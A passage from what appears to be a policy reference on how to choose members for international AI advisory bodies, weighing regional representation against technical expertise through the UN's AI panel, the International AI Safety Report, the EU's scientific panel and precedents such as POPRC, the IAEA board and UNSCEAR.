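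Even with access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. But access does seem to allow firmer conclusions. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR credited deeper access with letting it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

Appointing company employees, some of whom already sit on the UN panel, would solve only part of the problem. Cotra says that researchers at AI companies learn about other companies' work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. An employee would therefore know at most one company's secrets, and serving in a personal capacity would not release them from a confidentiality agreement.

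### The contrast with climate science

Scientists outside government and industry can see most of the evidence about climate change. The IPCC's authors mainly assess published papers, and researchers almost anywhere can download the main temperature records and satellite measurements. Paywalls and other obstacles are serious for authors from developing countries, but funding could reduce them. In AI, companies leave some of their test results unpublished, and paying for better library access would not let outside experts read those results.

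This makes the IPCC a weaker model for an AI treaty than it first appears. Its organisers can be fairly confident that the leading academics they choose have seen the important evidence. According to Cotra, a "massive information asymmetry" makes it hard for scientists outside the AI companies to contribute to discussions of safety standards.

Chemicals are a closer comparison, because manufacturers often know more than anyone else about what they make, as the industry representative did in POPRC's review of octaBDE. But a chemical stays the same for decades, while a company may replace an AI model within months. Independent laboratories can also buy and test a chemical, but outsiders cannot buy an AI model that a company has not released.

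### What outsiders can still study

People outside AI companies can also gather evidence about AI. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model, alter it and examine its internal workings. A computer scientist in Lagos could retrain such a model on Hausa text, or remove its safeguards and test what it then does, without asking anyone's permission.

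At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. That gap hardly matters for most questions about how people use AI, but it matters more if a committee has to warn governments about a new ability before it spreads. Researchers also can't learn anything from open weights about a company's internal monitoring, the subject on which the withheld examples changed METR's view, and many universities lack the hardware for the largest models.

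Some governments employ experts with unusual access to AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the safeguards against cyberattacks turned off, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. The institute's staff could tell a treaty committee much of what company employees know about models' dangerous abilities, without having the same financial interest. But they work for a government, and few governments have an institute that companies would trust with such a test. Kenya was the only African member when governments launched an international network of these institutes in 2024.

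Many trained researchers from developing countries also work abroad, so counting experts by where they work understates how many those countries have produced. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top AI researchers had moved to another country. Some of those from Africa or South Asia will know both a local language and how an American laboratory works, a combination that would be hard to find any other way.

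AI experts who have emigrated could greatly reduce the expertise lost to a regional quota, provided that they kept in touch with the country they left. This would also depend on whether the organisers assigned experts to regions by citizenship or by workplace. Raji, for example, a Nigerian lawyer studying for a doctorate in Illinois, would count towards Africa's seats by citizenship and towards those of Western Europe and Others by workplace.

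## How existing AI panels chose their members

When governments agreed in September 2024 to create the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they did not settle who would sit on it or who would choose its members. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on these questions in 2025. They issued five drafts between March and July, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, and changed the rules for choosing members in every one.

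### Two committees, then one list

The diplomats began in February with a short paper on what governments seemed to want, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Members would be independent experts chosen for scientific merit, with a balance of regions, genders, cultures and languages. A selection committee would oversee open nominations. The paper did not explain what the committee should do if choosing the strongest candidates on merit did not produce that balance.

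In the first full draft, in March, the diplomats proposed a separate committee for each aim. The Secretary-General would appoint an expert committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The Assembly would divide the 40 advisory seats equally among the UN regional groups, according to the draft text reproduced in comments by the technology industry association CCIA (2025). Each group would get eight seats, the same quota as in the model earlier in this reference.

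Equal numbers would not have given the regions much power, because the 20 experts would have picked the research topics, appointed the chairs of the working groups and overseen every report. The 40 elected members would have contributed to reports that the experts led. Any weaker candidates let in by a regional quota could therefore have done little harm, but a government that wanted more say over the reports would also have gained little from having a national among the 40.

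Outside groups disagreed about who should be eligible under the draft. CCIA argued that the panel had to include industry representatives because so much of the expertise is in the private sector. ICC (2025), a business organisation, welcomed the rule that members would serve in a personal capacity and asked for a nomination process open to others besides governments.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would have barred current government and company employees from the expert committee, but not former ones. Governments would have sat on a separate council of 40 states, with three or four from each region and the rest chosen in open elections. The council would have approved the list of experts and could have changed the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote, so political influence would have been kept out of the drafting but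 allowed afterwards.

In May the diplomats replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40, to be chosen by an independent appointment committee. States would nominate and elect ten members of the appointment committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Governments would then have argued over who sat on the appointment committee instead of the panel.

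The proposal for an appointment committee lasted less than three weeks. Under the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that this process replaced the committee. In their covering letter (United Nations, 2025), the diplomats said the draft included "bridging proposals" on points where governments disagreed.

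The June draft did not reconcile the opposing positions at first. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, reports that the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, said it could not support the draft and stressed the primacy of member states. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, objected that the draft gave states too much control. This complaint seems weaker because governments would have elected half of the people choosing the panel under the May draft, but could only approve or reject someone else's list under the June draft.

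### The final rule

Over the summer, negotiators kept changing the text's limit on members from one place and its provision on what the Secretary-General should do with governments' nominations.

| Text | Limit on members | Governments' nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | None | "Due consideration", along with other nominations |
| Third revision, 24 June | Two per nationality | "Due consideration", along with other nominations |
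| Fourth revision, 17 July | Two per affiliation | Not mentioned |
| Resolution, 26 August | Two per nationality and two per affiliation | "Due consideration"; other nominations not mentioned |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus, provides for a panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends members based on their "outstanding expertise", a mix of disciplines, and geographic and gender balance. UN employees cannot be members. The resolution also limits how many members can share a nationality. This limit first appeared in the third revision of the draft. Negotiators removed it and the reference to government nominations from the fourth revision, then restored both in the adopted text.

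In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, describes the dispute over nominations. The bloc wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts and to have a loose role in guiding how the panel was run. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke argued for one side, but the changes to the text fit this account.

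Developing countries got only part of what they wanted. Under "due consideration", the Secretary-General must look at a government's candidate but does not have to choose them, and governments have no role in running the panel or approving its reports. Governments kept some influence because the Assembly can decide at a 2027 review whether the panel continues, and because the panel depends partly on voluntary contributions from states and other donors.

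Under these rules, a computer scientist in Lagos could apply without the Nigerian government's support, which would be impossible for a committee such as POPRC. The government could still back a rival, and nobody outside the selection process would know how much its backing had influenced the choice.

### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 was appointed. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN News (2026) reported that Amandeep Gill, the head of that office, told journalists the experts were chosen for globally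 recognised expertise, with geography and gender also considered.

The panel has 19 women and 21 men. The table below groups its members by the nationalities listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* and compares the result with two formulas the UN could have used.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Equal split | Split by number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 8 | 11.2 |
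| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 8 | 6.0 |

Western Europe and Others has two and a half times as many seats as it would have if seats were allocated by number of states, and every other region has fewer than it would have on that basis. The panel is still far more balanced than Saeri and colleagues' sample of AI-risk experts. It has eight Africans, and about half as many North Americans and Europeans as a panel of 40 would have if it matched that sample.

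It is hard to say how much expertise the panel gave up for this regional balance, because the UN's FAQ gives the total number of applicants but not how many came from each region or how strong they were. The panel's makeup looks more like the model's floor of three seats per region than its quota of eight. If the selectors did treat geography as a floor, the loss of expertise was probably modest.

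According to their official biographies, about 27 of the 40 members work mainly at universities and seven mainly for companies. The others include a journalist, staff of public research institutes and the chief AI officer of a health organisation. Most are computer scientists or engineers. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, counted two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. One lawyer may be enough for a panel that only summarises research, but probably not for a treaty's committee.

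Counting members by where they work instead, Kherroubi Garcia found nine in the United States and four in the United Kingdom, while the number in Africa fell from eight to three. Of those three, two are at universities, in Pretoria and Kampala, and the third, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Nigeria's member, Rita Orji, is a professor in Canada.

Kherroubi Garcia points out that people who move abroad are still Nigerian or Senegalese, and that experience of two countries can improve their science. This is a fair defence of the members, but it does little to address the effect on the universities they left.

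### What the cap limits

The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers, but the nationality cap limits them to a combined four of the 40 seats, all of which they hold. Germany is the only other country with two seats, and 34 countries have one each.

The cap cannot explain most of this variety. With two members per country, the selectors could have filled the panel from 20 countries. They chose people from 37, presumably to meet the separate requirement for geographical balance. A future Secretary-General who cared less about balance could choose a much narrower panel without breaking the cap.

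Nor does the cap limit the influence of American companies. Four members work mainly for US technology firms, and none of them is American:

| Member | Employer | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Ethiopia |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | France |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Germany |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Italy |

The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are both university professors. US companies employ four other members. The limit of two members per affiliation applies to each employer separately, so ten companies could still supply half of the panel.

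Oweke says the panel's independence from large technology companies was one of the few aims governments widely agreed on, and doubts the panel can achieve it with these four members. A panel without company researchers would know even less about how companies build their systems, but it is not clear that these four fill that gap. Only Nickel's official biography mentions frontier AI, while Tadesse's describes work with governments and non-profits and Barral's stresses healthcare. The panel may now appear to have a conflict of interest without having gained much inside knowledge of the most advanced models.

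A cap can also miss changes in employment, as the Chinese seats show. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs a research laboratory. An affiliation rule would count only the laboratory, although experience of running very large computing systems is probably one of Wang's main contributions to the panel.

### The vote

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no vote.

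The United States had asked for the vote. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate AI. These were objections to having a UN panel at all. Including two Americans on the list did not resolve them, and adding one or two more probably would not have either.

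Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and Ukraine's representative said this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The war between the two countries must have made any Russian nominee hard for Ukraine to accept, but its stated objection was to Neznamov's employer, and a rule on nationality cannot address such a conflict of interest.

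Voting on a complete list also had a drawback, because a state that objected to one person could only abstain or vote against all 40. The advantage was that governments could not trade votes for individual candidates, as they do in elections to the human rights committees. Any bargaining had to happen before the Secretary-General published the list, when it would be harder to see.

Some governments were pleased to have a national on the panel. At a briefing in June, Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates welcomed their own members, and the Polish delegate said the country was "happy and proud", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. But Indonesia, Kenya and Nepal, which had no national on the panel, supported it just as warmly. Diplomats are polite to a new body that has not yet reported anything unwelcome, so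 neither kind of praise is much evidence that they will use its advice.

### How the members worked together

In March the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Neither the resolution nor governments had given the panel rules of procedure. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states sets the rules, but this panel's members had to write their own while also writing a report.

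The members divided the work among seven groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to human rights, and each member chose where to contribute. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. According to Bengio, most members had two or three meetings a week. They met in person in Madrid in April, and Bengio asked governments to pay for more such meetings because this one had made the work much quicker.

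No member could block the report. At the end, each could read the whole text and either sign off or have a disagreement recorded, and no member asked to have one recorded. This procedure avoids the single-member veto that delayed some decisions on chemicals, while still letting a member from a small country put an objection on record.

Ressa told the Assembly that national differences had not been the hardest part, and that members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues. This is encouraging, but the panel had an easier task than POPRC did with endosulfan. Because it was summarising research and making no recommendations, no member had to defend a national industry against a ban.

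The members may also have reached some of their agreement by leaving things out. Ressa said that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government cannot tell from such a report which stronger warnings the members discussed, or who resisted them.

Ressa's account suggests that members' origins affected what the panel emphasised. The debate ran "from risks to opportunities", and members from developing countries were a strong voice in the search for opportunities. Their governments also wanted this. India's delegate, for instance, said that risks should not become the panel's only focus. The members may have been reflecting their governments' wishes, or they may have seen more clearly what AI could do for a hospital with too few doctors.

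### Reactions to the first report

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed, and governments discussed it in Geneva the following week. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

The most detailed criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), who argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either companies or states. The panel's report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which has its roots in technology wealth) but omitted the amount and conditions of each contribution, as well as members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did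 not come from someone opposed to the idea.

They also objected to the report's evidence. Its claims about what AI can do relied heavily on material from AI developers or people close to them, even though the report warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The criticism of method is fair, but outsiders lacked access, so the panel had few alternatives, and a different 40 members would have had the same difficulty.

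Tucker and colleagues' criticism most relevant to selection was that the report gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. These priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The panel had not explained how it ranked topics, so readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or its members' interests. If Tucker and colleagues are right, regional balance did not stop a few prominent people from setting the agenda. But they inferred this from the finished report, and the drafts might show that members from many regions wanted the same emphasis.

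The co-chairs had answered some of these points before the report came out. Ressa told the Assembly in June that members had to update their disclosures of interests continually, and that there were strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. Bengio explained the sign-off procedure. According to the UN's FAQ, the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line.

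These answers don't settle whether the panel's disagreements are visible. Ressa said that dissent "stays visible", but Tucker and colleagues found only a note that no member endorsed every point. Ressa may have meant that it was visible to the other members. If the panel published who had disagreed about what, researchers could check whether members divided by region, employer or discipline, which they cannot do from a consensus text.

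### The International AI Safety Report

Governments had already tried another way of combining expertise and representation. At a summit in November 2023, the United Kingdom announced a report on the safety of advanced AI and commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. He leads a team of writers chosen for their expertise, with no seats reserved for regions.

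Representation comes through a separate advisory panel, whose members are nominated by the 30 countries that the United Kingdom invited to the summit, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They advise the chair on the content and promote the findings in their own countries. Governments have nominated different kinds of people. The UK government reports that Canada chose its chief science adviser and Brazil chose a university professor. As of July 2025, Australia had not filled its place.

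A government can therefore give its views without putting a weaker candidate among the writers. The structure resembles the UN's abandoned draft of March 2025, with experts in charge and a more representative group advising them. The main difference is that the British government settled the membership when it wrote the guest list for a summit, rather than dividing seats among all the world's regions. The more than 160 UN member states without a nominee had no part in that decision and no election in which to challenge it.

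The simpler process was much faster. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, six months after the summit, and its first full report in January 2025. After agreeing to create a panel, the UN took about 17 months to appoint its members. The members then produced a preliminary report about as quickly as Bengio's team had. The delay came from negotiating over who would choose the members, not from the difficulty of getting people from 37 countries to write together.

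The UN panel has since used the report. Ressa called it an important source for the panel's work and said the panel had relied on its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. This shows that a much more representative group can accept a text by writers chosen for expertise. The evidence would be stronger if Bengio did not chair both bodies, and because he does, a government should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation. The panel's use of the report also doesn't show whether the 160 or so countries without a nominee trust the original report.

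Since the two bodies review much of the same research, someone could test whether their membership affects the quality of their reports. Outside specialists could compare passages on the same subject without knowing which report each came from, and mark errors, omissions and overconfident claims. The comparison would have to leave out passages where the UN panel relied on the other report.

### The EU's scientific panel

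The scientific panel of independent experts set up under the EU's AI Act has a narrower job. It helps the European Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models and can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission chooses the members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise and must ensure fair gender and geographical representation.

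The Commission's 2025 rules for the panel allow up to 60 members, at least four-fifths of whom must be nationals of EU countries or of the few other European countries that take part in the EU's single market. A full panel therefore has at most 12 places for everyone else. "Geographical representation" here mostly means balance within Europe. That focus is reasonable for a body that advises on European law, but it makes the panel a poor model for a treaty whose members include Nigeria and Indonesia.

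The rule on employers is a more useful example. Members of the EU panel must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, so the four employees of US technology companies on the UN panel could not serve on it. The EU loses whatever such people know about their employers' work, but the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

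The UN panel has no such powers and relies on what companies publish or what their employees are free to tell it. In principle, the EU's experts can see evidence about a model without working for the company that made it. Whether the EU's arrangement works better than having company researchers on the panel will depend on how often the Commission uses its powers when the panel asks, and on how much the companies hand over.

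## Ways to combine the two aims in an AI treaty

Treaty drafters can get both regional representation and technical expertise without relying on one committee to provide both by itself. They can divide the work between two groups, let a committee bring in outsiders, tell governments which skills are missing before they nominate anyone, or reserve seats for the countries with the most expertise. Governments have tried all four approaches in other fields, and each has had different problems.

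### A small expert group under a representative committee

An AI treaty could have specialists write the advice and a larger committee, with members from every region, comment on it or approve it. The UN's abandoned draft of March 2025 proposed this arrangement, and the International AI Safety Report uses it.

The difficulty is deciding how much power to give the larger committee. If it can only comment, governments may decide that its seats are not worth having. If it can rewrite the text, which Morse and colleagues proposed allowing by a two-thirds vote, it can change a finding for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A middle course would let it send a draft back once, with written reasons, but not change the wording.

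Governments can also influence the experts before any vote. Flues and colleagues suspected that governments with seats on the Clean Development Mechanism's board did this. An AI treaty could discourage it by requiring the experts to publish their first draft, so that anyone could see what changed afterward. If the draft relied on company secrets, the experts could publish only its conclusions.

### A representative committee with invited specialists

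On POPRC, the Stockholm Convention's chemicals committee, government-designated experts have the votes, and up to 30 specialists attend as guests. The committee writes the criteria for choosing guests from its roster, and the Conference of the Parties (COP) approves those criteria. Guests can join the working groups on particular chemicals, but a committee member has to chair each group. The convention pays for guests from developing countries to attend, so the number invited depends partly on the budget.

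The committee decides whether a guest from industry has a conflict of interest, but only the COP can decide whether a member has one. Inviting industry guests this way would suit an AI treaty well, because an engineer from an AI company could explain how a system works without getting a vote on whether the treaty should cover it.

The weakness of inviting outside experts is that members must know enough to choose the right people and judge what they say. When POPRC invited two specialists to settle the dispute over chlorinated paraffins, the specialists contradicted each other and the committee still could not agree. Even setting up a roster can be hard, as UN System-Wide Earthwatch noted of the desertification convention's science committee. In AI, many of the people most worth inviting work for companies that could refuse to let them speak.

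### A published list of needed skills

Before the 2023 round of elections to its Legal and Technical Commission, the International Seabed Authority told governments what expertise the Commission needed and which fields were under-represented. Earlier commissions had few environmental scientists, and Hassanali and colleagues report that more were elected in that round. The Commission also grew to 41 members, so the extra seats may explain some of the increase.

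A skills list can only be advisory. Hassanali and colleagues think a COP may exceed its powers if it tells a state what its candidate should specialise in, so they suggest that voters use the list to choose between candidates. This works only if there are more candidates than seats, which would seldom happen under their plan for the High Seas Treaty. Without spare candidates, the regional groups would have to apply the list themselves.

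So few candidates have traditional knowledge that Hassanali and colleagues suggest reserving places for people who have it, outside the regional allocation, rather than relying on a list. An AI treaty could also reserve a few places for experienced testers of frontier systems, who are similarly scarce.

Writing the list of skills means taking each of the treaty's duties and asking what someone would have to know to carry it out. During the High Seas Treaty talks, the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, said that such a list should be updated regularly and that the committee should be able to report gaps in its own membership. The Montreal Protocol's rules on a published list of skills serve a similar purpose. A list for AI would need more frequent updates than one for chemicals or fisheries, because experience of testing models goes out of date so fast.

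Whoever writes the list of qualifications has a good deal of power over who gets in. Requiring experience of training models above a certain size would exclude nearly everyone outside a few companies in two countries, while requiring only "knowledge of AI" would exclude almost nobody.

### Seats for the most advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects it for military misuse, reserves seats on its Board of Governors for states that lead in nuclear technology. The Board is a political body of 35 states, not an advisory committee, but its seat rule is the best-known formula for combining regional representation with technical expertise.

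Under Article VI of the agency's statute, the outgoing board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of materials such as uranium. The statute divides the world into eight regions, and if a region has no state among the ten, the board adds the most advanced state from that region. All the member states then elect another 22, with a set number from each region.

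The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in each region. This guarantees a place to the countries with the most knowledge and the most at stake, and it gives every region a technical leader on the board. However, the statute does not define "most advanced", so politics can influence the choice. In 1977 the board designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the most advanced state in Africa. South Africa was a major uranium producer and well ahead of Egypt technically, but most of the board would no longer accept its apartheid government as a member.

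For AI, there are even more measures to argue about. The United States and China would qualify on almost any of them, so states would argue over the remaining places. Canada and France would do well if the measure were the number of leading researchers, while a country with little research but many new data centres would prefer to count chips.

Reserving a seat for a state does not guarantee that an expert will fill it. The American government, for example, could appoint an official who has never worked on a frontier AI system, unless the treaty also required relevant experience.

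### How the UN's radiation committee grew

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is a closer precedent, because it is an advisory body. It reviews evidence on people's exposure to radiation and its effects on them. When governments designed it in 1955, a few nuclear states had much of the expertise and a strong interest in the findings. The United States had already told the UN that, according to its data, properly safeguarded nuclear tests did not threaten human health.

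The original proposal named 11 states, each of which would send one scientist. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) records arguments similar to those about the AI panel. The British delegate wanted the most experienced scientists and said that geography should not be "the dominant consideration in so exceptional a case". The American delegate thought that more than 11 members would be unwieldy. India's delegate warned against creating "an oligarchy in the field of atomic energy", and argued that countries with no commitments in the field might be the best qualified to examine the facts.

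Ecuador's delegate, speaking for 20 Latin American countries, complained that the English-speaking countries would have four seats and Latin America only one. The group asked for Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt to be added, and said their scientists were as good as the others. All four were added, and the committee began with 15 members.

Japan was among the committee's original 11 members, although it had no nuclear weapons and had not yet joined the UN. More than half a century later, the committee still judged studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to be the most informative single source on whole-body radiation exposure, according to the United Nations' *Amid 'Renaissance of Nuclear Energy', Users Eager to Evaluate Risk, Establish Safety* (2010). A country can have essential evidence about a technology because the technology was used on its people. This is a stronger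 argument than fairness for giving seats to countries that use AI but do not build it.

Brazil's delegate defended the choice to appoint countries instead of individuals, arguing that a country's member could draw on everything its scientists knew, while an individual, "however outstanding", could offer only their own knowledge. The argument also applies to AI where a government has its own testers. For example, a British member could bring results from the AI Security Institute that no professor could obtain alone.

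By 2010 the committee had 21 members, about a ninth of all UN member states. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that the original 15 had been nearly a fifth. Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Ukraine wanted to join. The committee replied that its size suited a body that worked mostly by consensus, and that it preferred to invite outside experts for particular subjects. Ukraine, the site of the Chernobyl accident, said that observers could not contribute substantially to the discussions. Belarus complained that one existing member had contributed nothing. India refused to share its seat with another country in its region.

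Governments were also divided over money and membership criteria. The United Nations (2011) reported that in the next year's debate, a group of South American states wanted more funding before any enlargement, and Sudan feared that the proposed approach to membership would politicise the committee. The General Assembly nevertheless admitted all six countries that December. The offer to invite their experts had not satisfied these countries, so a POPRC-style list of invited experts might not satisfy governments that want a seat on an AI committee.

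Since then, states have had to follow a timetable to join. Under the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2019), a resolution adopted in December 2018, the Secretary-General submits a list of interested countries every ten years. Each country sends a scientist as an observer, who must set out in the first year what the country could contribute. The Assembly decides on membership in the fourth year, after considering the committee's advice and reviewing the cost. Four years after each enlargement, the Secretary-General reports on how it has affected the committee's effectiveness, quality of work and regional balance.

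In a separate vote, only Israel and the United States opposed the procedure's clause giving the Assembly the final decision, according to the UN General Assembly. Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which were still observers in the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2020), have since joined the committee through this procedure. The committee now has 31 members, about 16% of UN member states.

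UNSCEAR has roughly doubled in size in seven decades. The UN's committee on outer space has grown much faster, from 24 members in 1959 to 104 now, according to UNOOSA's *Members of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*. There is little sign that gradual growth damaged UNSCEAR's science. In 2018, when UNSCEAR had 27 members, the IAEA and the World Health Organization said that international radiation safety standards could not be developed without its work. Both are partners of the committee, which may have made their assessment more favorable.

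An AI treaty could usefully copy the trial period and the report on each enlargement, but not the timetable, because a country could build or lose an AI industry while waiting for a decision. A country that first became interested in 2018, just after the first list, would have to wait for the 2027 list and then until about 2031 for a decision.

UNSCEAR also had trouble with the appointment of its scientific secretary, a post that no regional formula covers. In 2018 its annual session was postponed, partly because the UN Environment Programme had not filled the post. The members asked for an investigation to ensure that the job went to someone with the right scientific qualifications and credibility. Committee members who meet a few times a year depend heavily on their staff, and an AI committee would probably need staff who could test models themselves.

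### Which body to copy

The IPCC is a popular model for expert advice on AI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, praises it for seeking nominations widely, letting a bureau of experts choose authors, and expressing uncertainty on a fixed scale of likelihoods instead of forcing everyone to agree. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to try something similar. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so the organisers could reach far more specialists than a UN office.

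Bommasani calls a process legitimate if its participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. A treaty body's legitimacy depends instead on the judgment of governments, and most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have few papers at conferences like NeurIPS. Bommasani also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, though he thinks its existing conflict-of-interest procedures could be adapted. The conference would be a good source of candidates and reviewers for a treaty committee, but a poor replacement for the committee itself.

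The IPCC has also produced only six assessments since 1988. Li and Jiang consider bodies like it independent and open, but slow and only loosely connected to decisions. For the High Seas Treaty, they recommend a body that has more legal authority and responds faster, with limits on its powers and open oversight. Their analysis is theoretical, but their point about speed applies even more strongly to AI.

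The best kind of advisory body depends largely on the question it has to answer. An IPCC-style review suits a broad question such as how AI is changing employment, and the UN's AI panel already does this kind of work. Deciding which AI systems a treaty covers is more like deciding which chemicals to ban. It requires a recommendation about a particular item by a particular date, like those POPRC makes about chemicals.

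An AI committee modelled on POPRC would need a faster timetable, though. POPRC is required to meet only once a year, its technical documents go out three months before each meeting, and the pesticide endosulfan took a year to pass each stage of review. On this schedule, an AI committee would often be discussing models that their developers had already replaced.

### A 30-seat committee

Suppose an AI treaty covers only the most capable systems, and a committee of 30 recommends which ones qualify. The committee might have to revise a limit on the computing power used in training, then decide whether a new model below that limit is dangerous enough to be covered anyway. If the treaty covers too many systems, a start-up in Nairobi will have to meet rules written for the largest companies, but if it covers too few, it will miss some of the systems it was meant to control.

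The seats could be divided in at least three ways:

- **A regional committee.** Each UN regional group has six seats. A skills list asks each group for one person who has built or tested frontier systems, three who know how people use AI, and two who know about rules and verification. The committee can invite ten guests.
- **An advanced-states committee.** The seven most advanced states each designate an expert, as does the leading state in any region that has none among the seven. These experts must have built or tested frontier systems. The other 20 seats go to the regions, four each.
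- **A two-tier committee.** An independent selection panel chooses ten experts for their skills, with no more than two from one country, and they draft the recommendations. Twenty reviewers nominated by governments, four from each region, can object.

The table assumes that the seven most advanced states are the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea. It also assumes that six of the two-tier committee's ten experts come from Western Europe and Others, three from Asia-Pacific and one from Africa.

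| | Regional | Advanced-states | Two-tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members by region** | | | |
| Africa | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Western Europe and Others | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| **Members by main expertise** | | | |
| Building frontier systems | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing them | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| How people use AI | 15 | 10 | 11 |
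| Rules and verification | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The two-tier committee would probably be the fastest. Ten experts can meet online at short notice, and the treaty could let their recommendation stand unless two-thirds of the reviewers, 14 of the 20, objected within a month. Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America would have 12 reviewers between them, so they would need two more from elsewhere to block a recommendation they all opposed.

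The regional committee could save time by using short-lived task teams, which the Pew Charitable Trusts proposed for the high seas. Each team would include outside specialists and examine a single proposal between meetings. The fisheries organisation for the South Pacific has used such a team to review the science on two undersea ridges. A team of one member from each region and three outside specialists might review an AI model in a few weeks, but the full committee would still have to meet and vote.

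The advanced-states committee would have more of the necessary skills among its own members, so it would have less need to wait for outside experts. Its speed would depend on the voting rule. If recommendations needed two-thirds of the 30 votes, blocking one would take 11, and the seven most advanced states could not do so alone. Under consensus, any one of them could delay a decision about its own companies for as long as POPRC spent on chlorinated paraffins.

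**Access to company information.** None of the three would see unpublished test results unless the treaty gave it something like the European Commission's power to demand documents. Companies would find it easier to trust ten experts bound by confidentiality than 30 members and ten guests. Members designated by advanced states might see more through their own governments but might not be free to share it.

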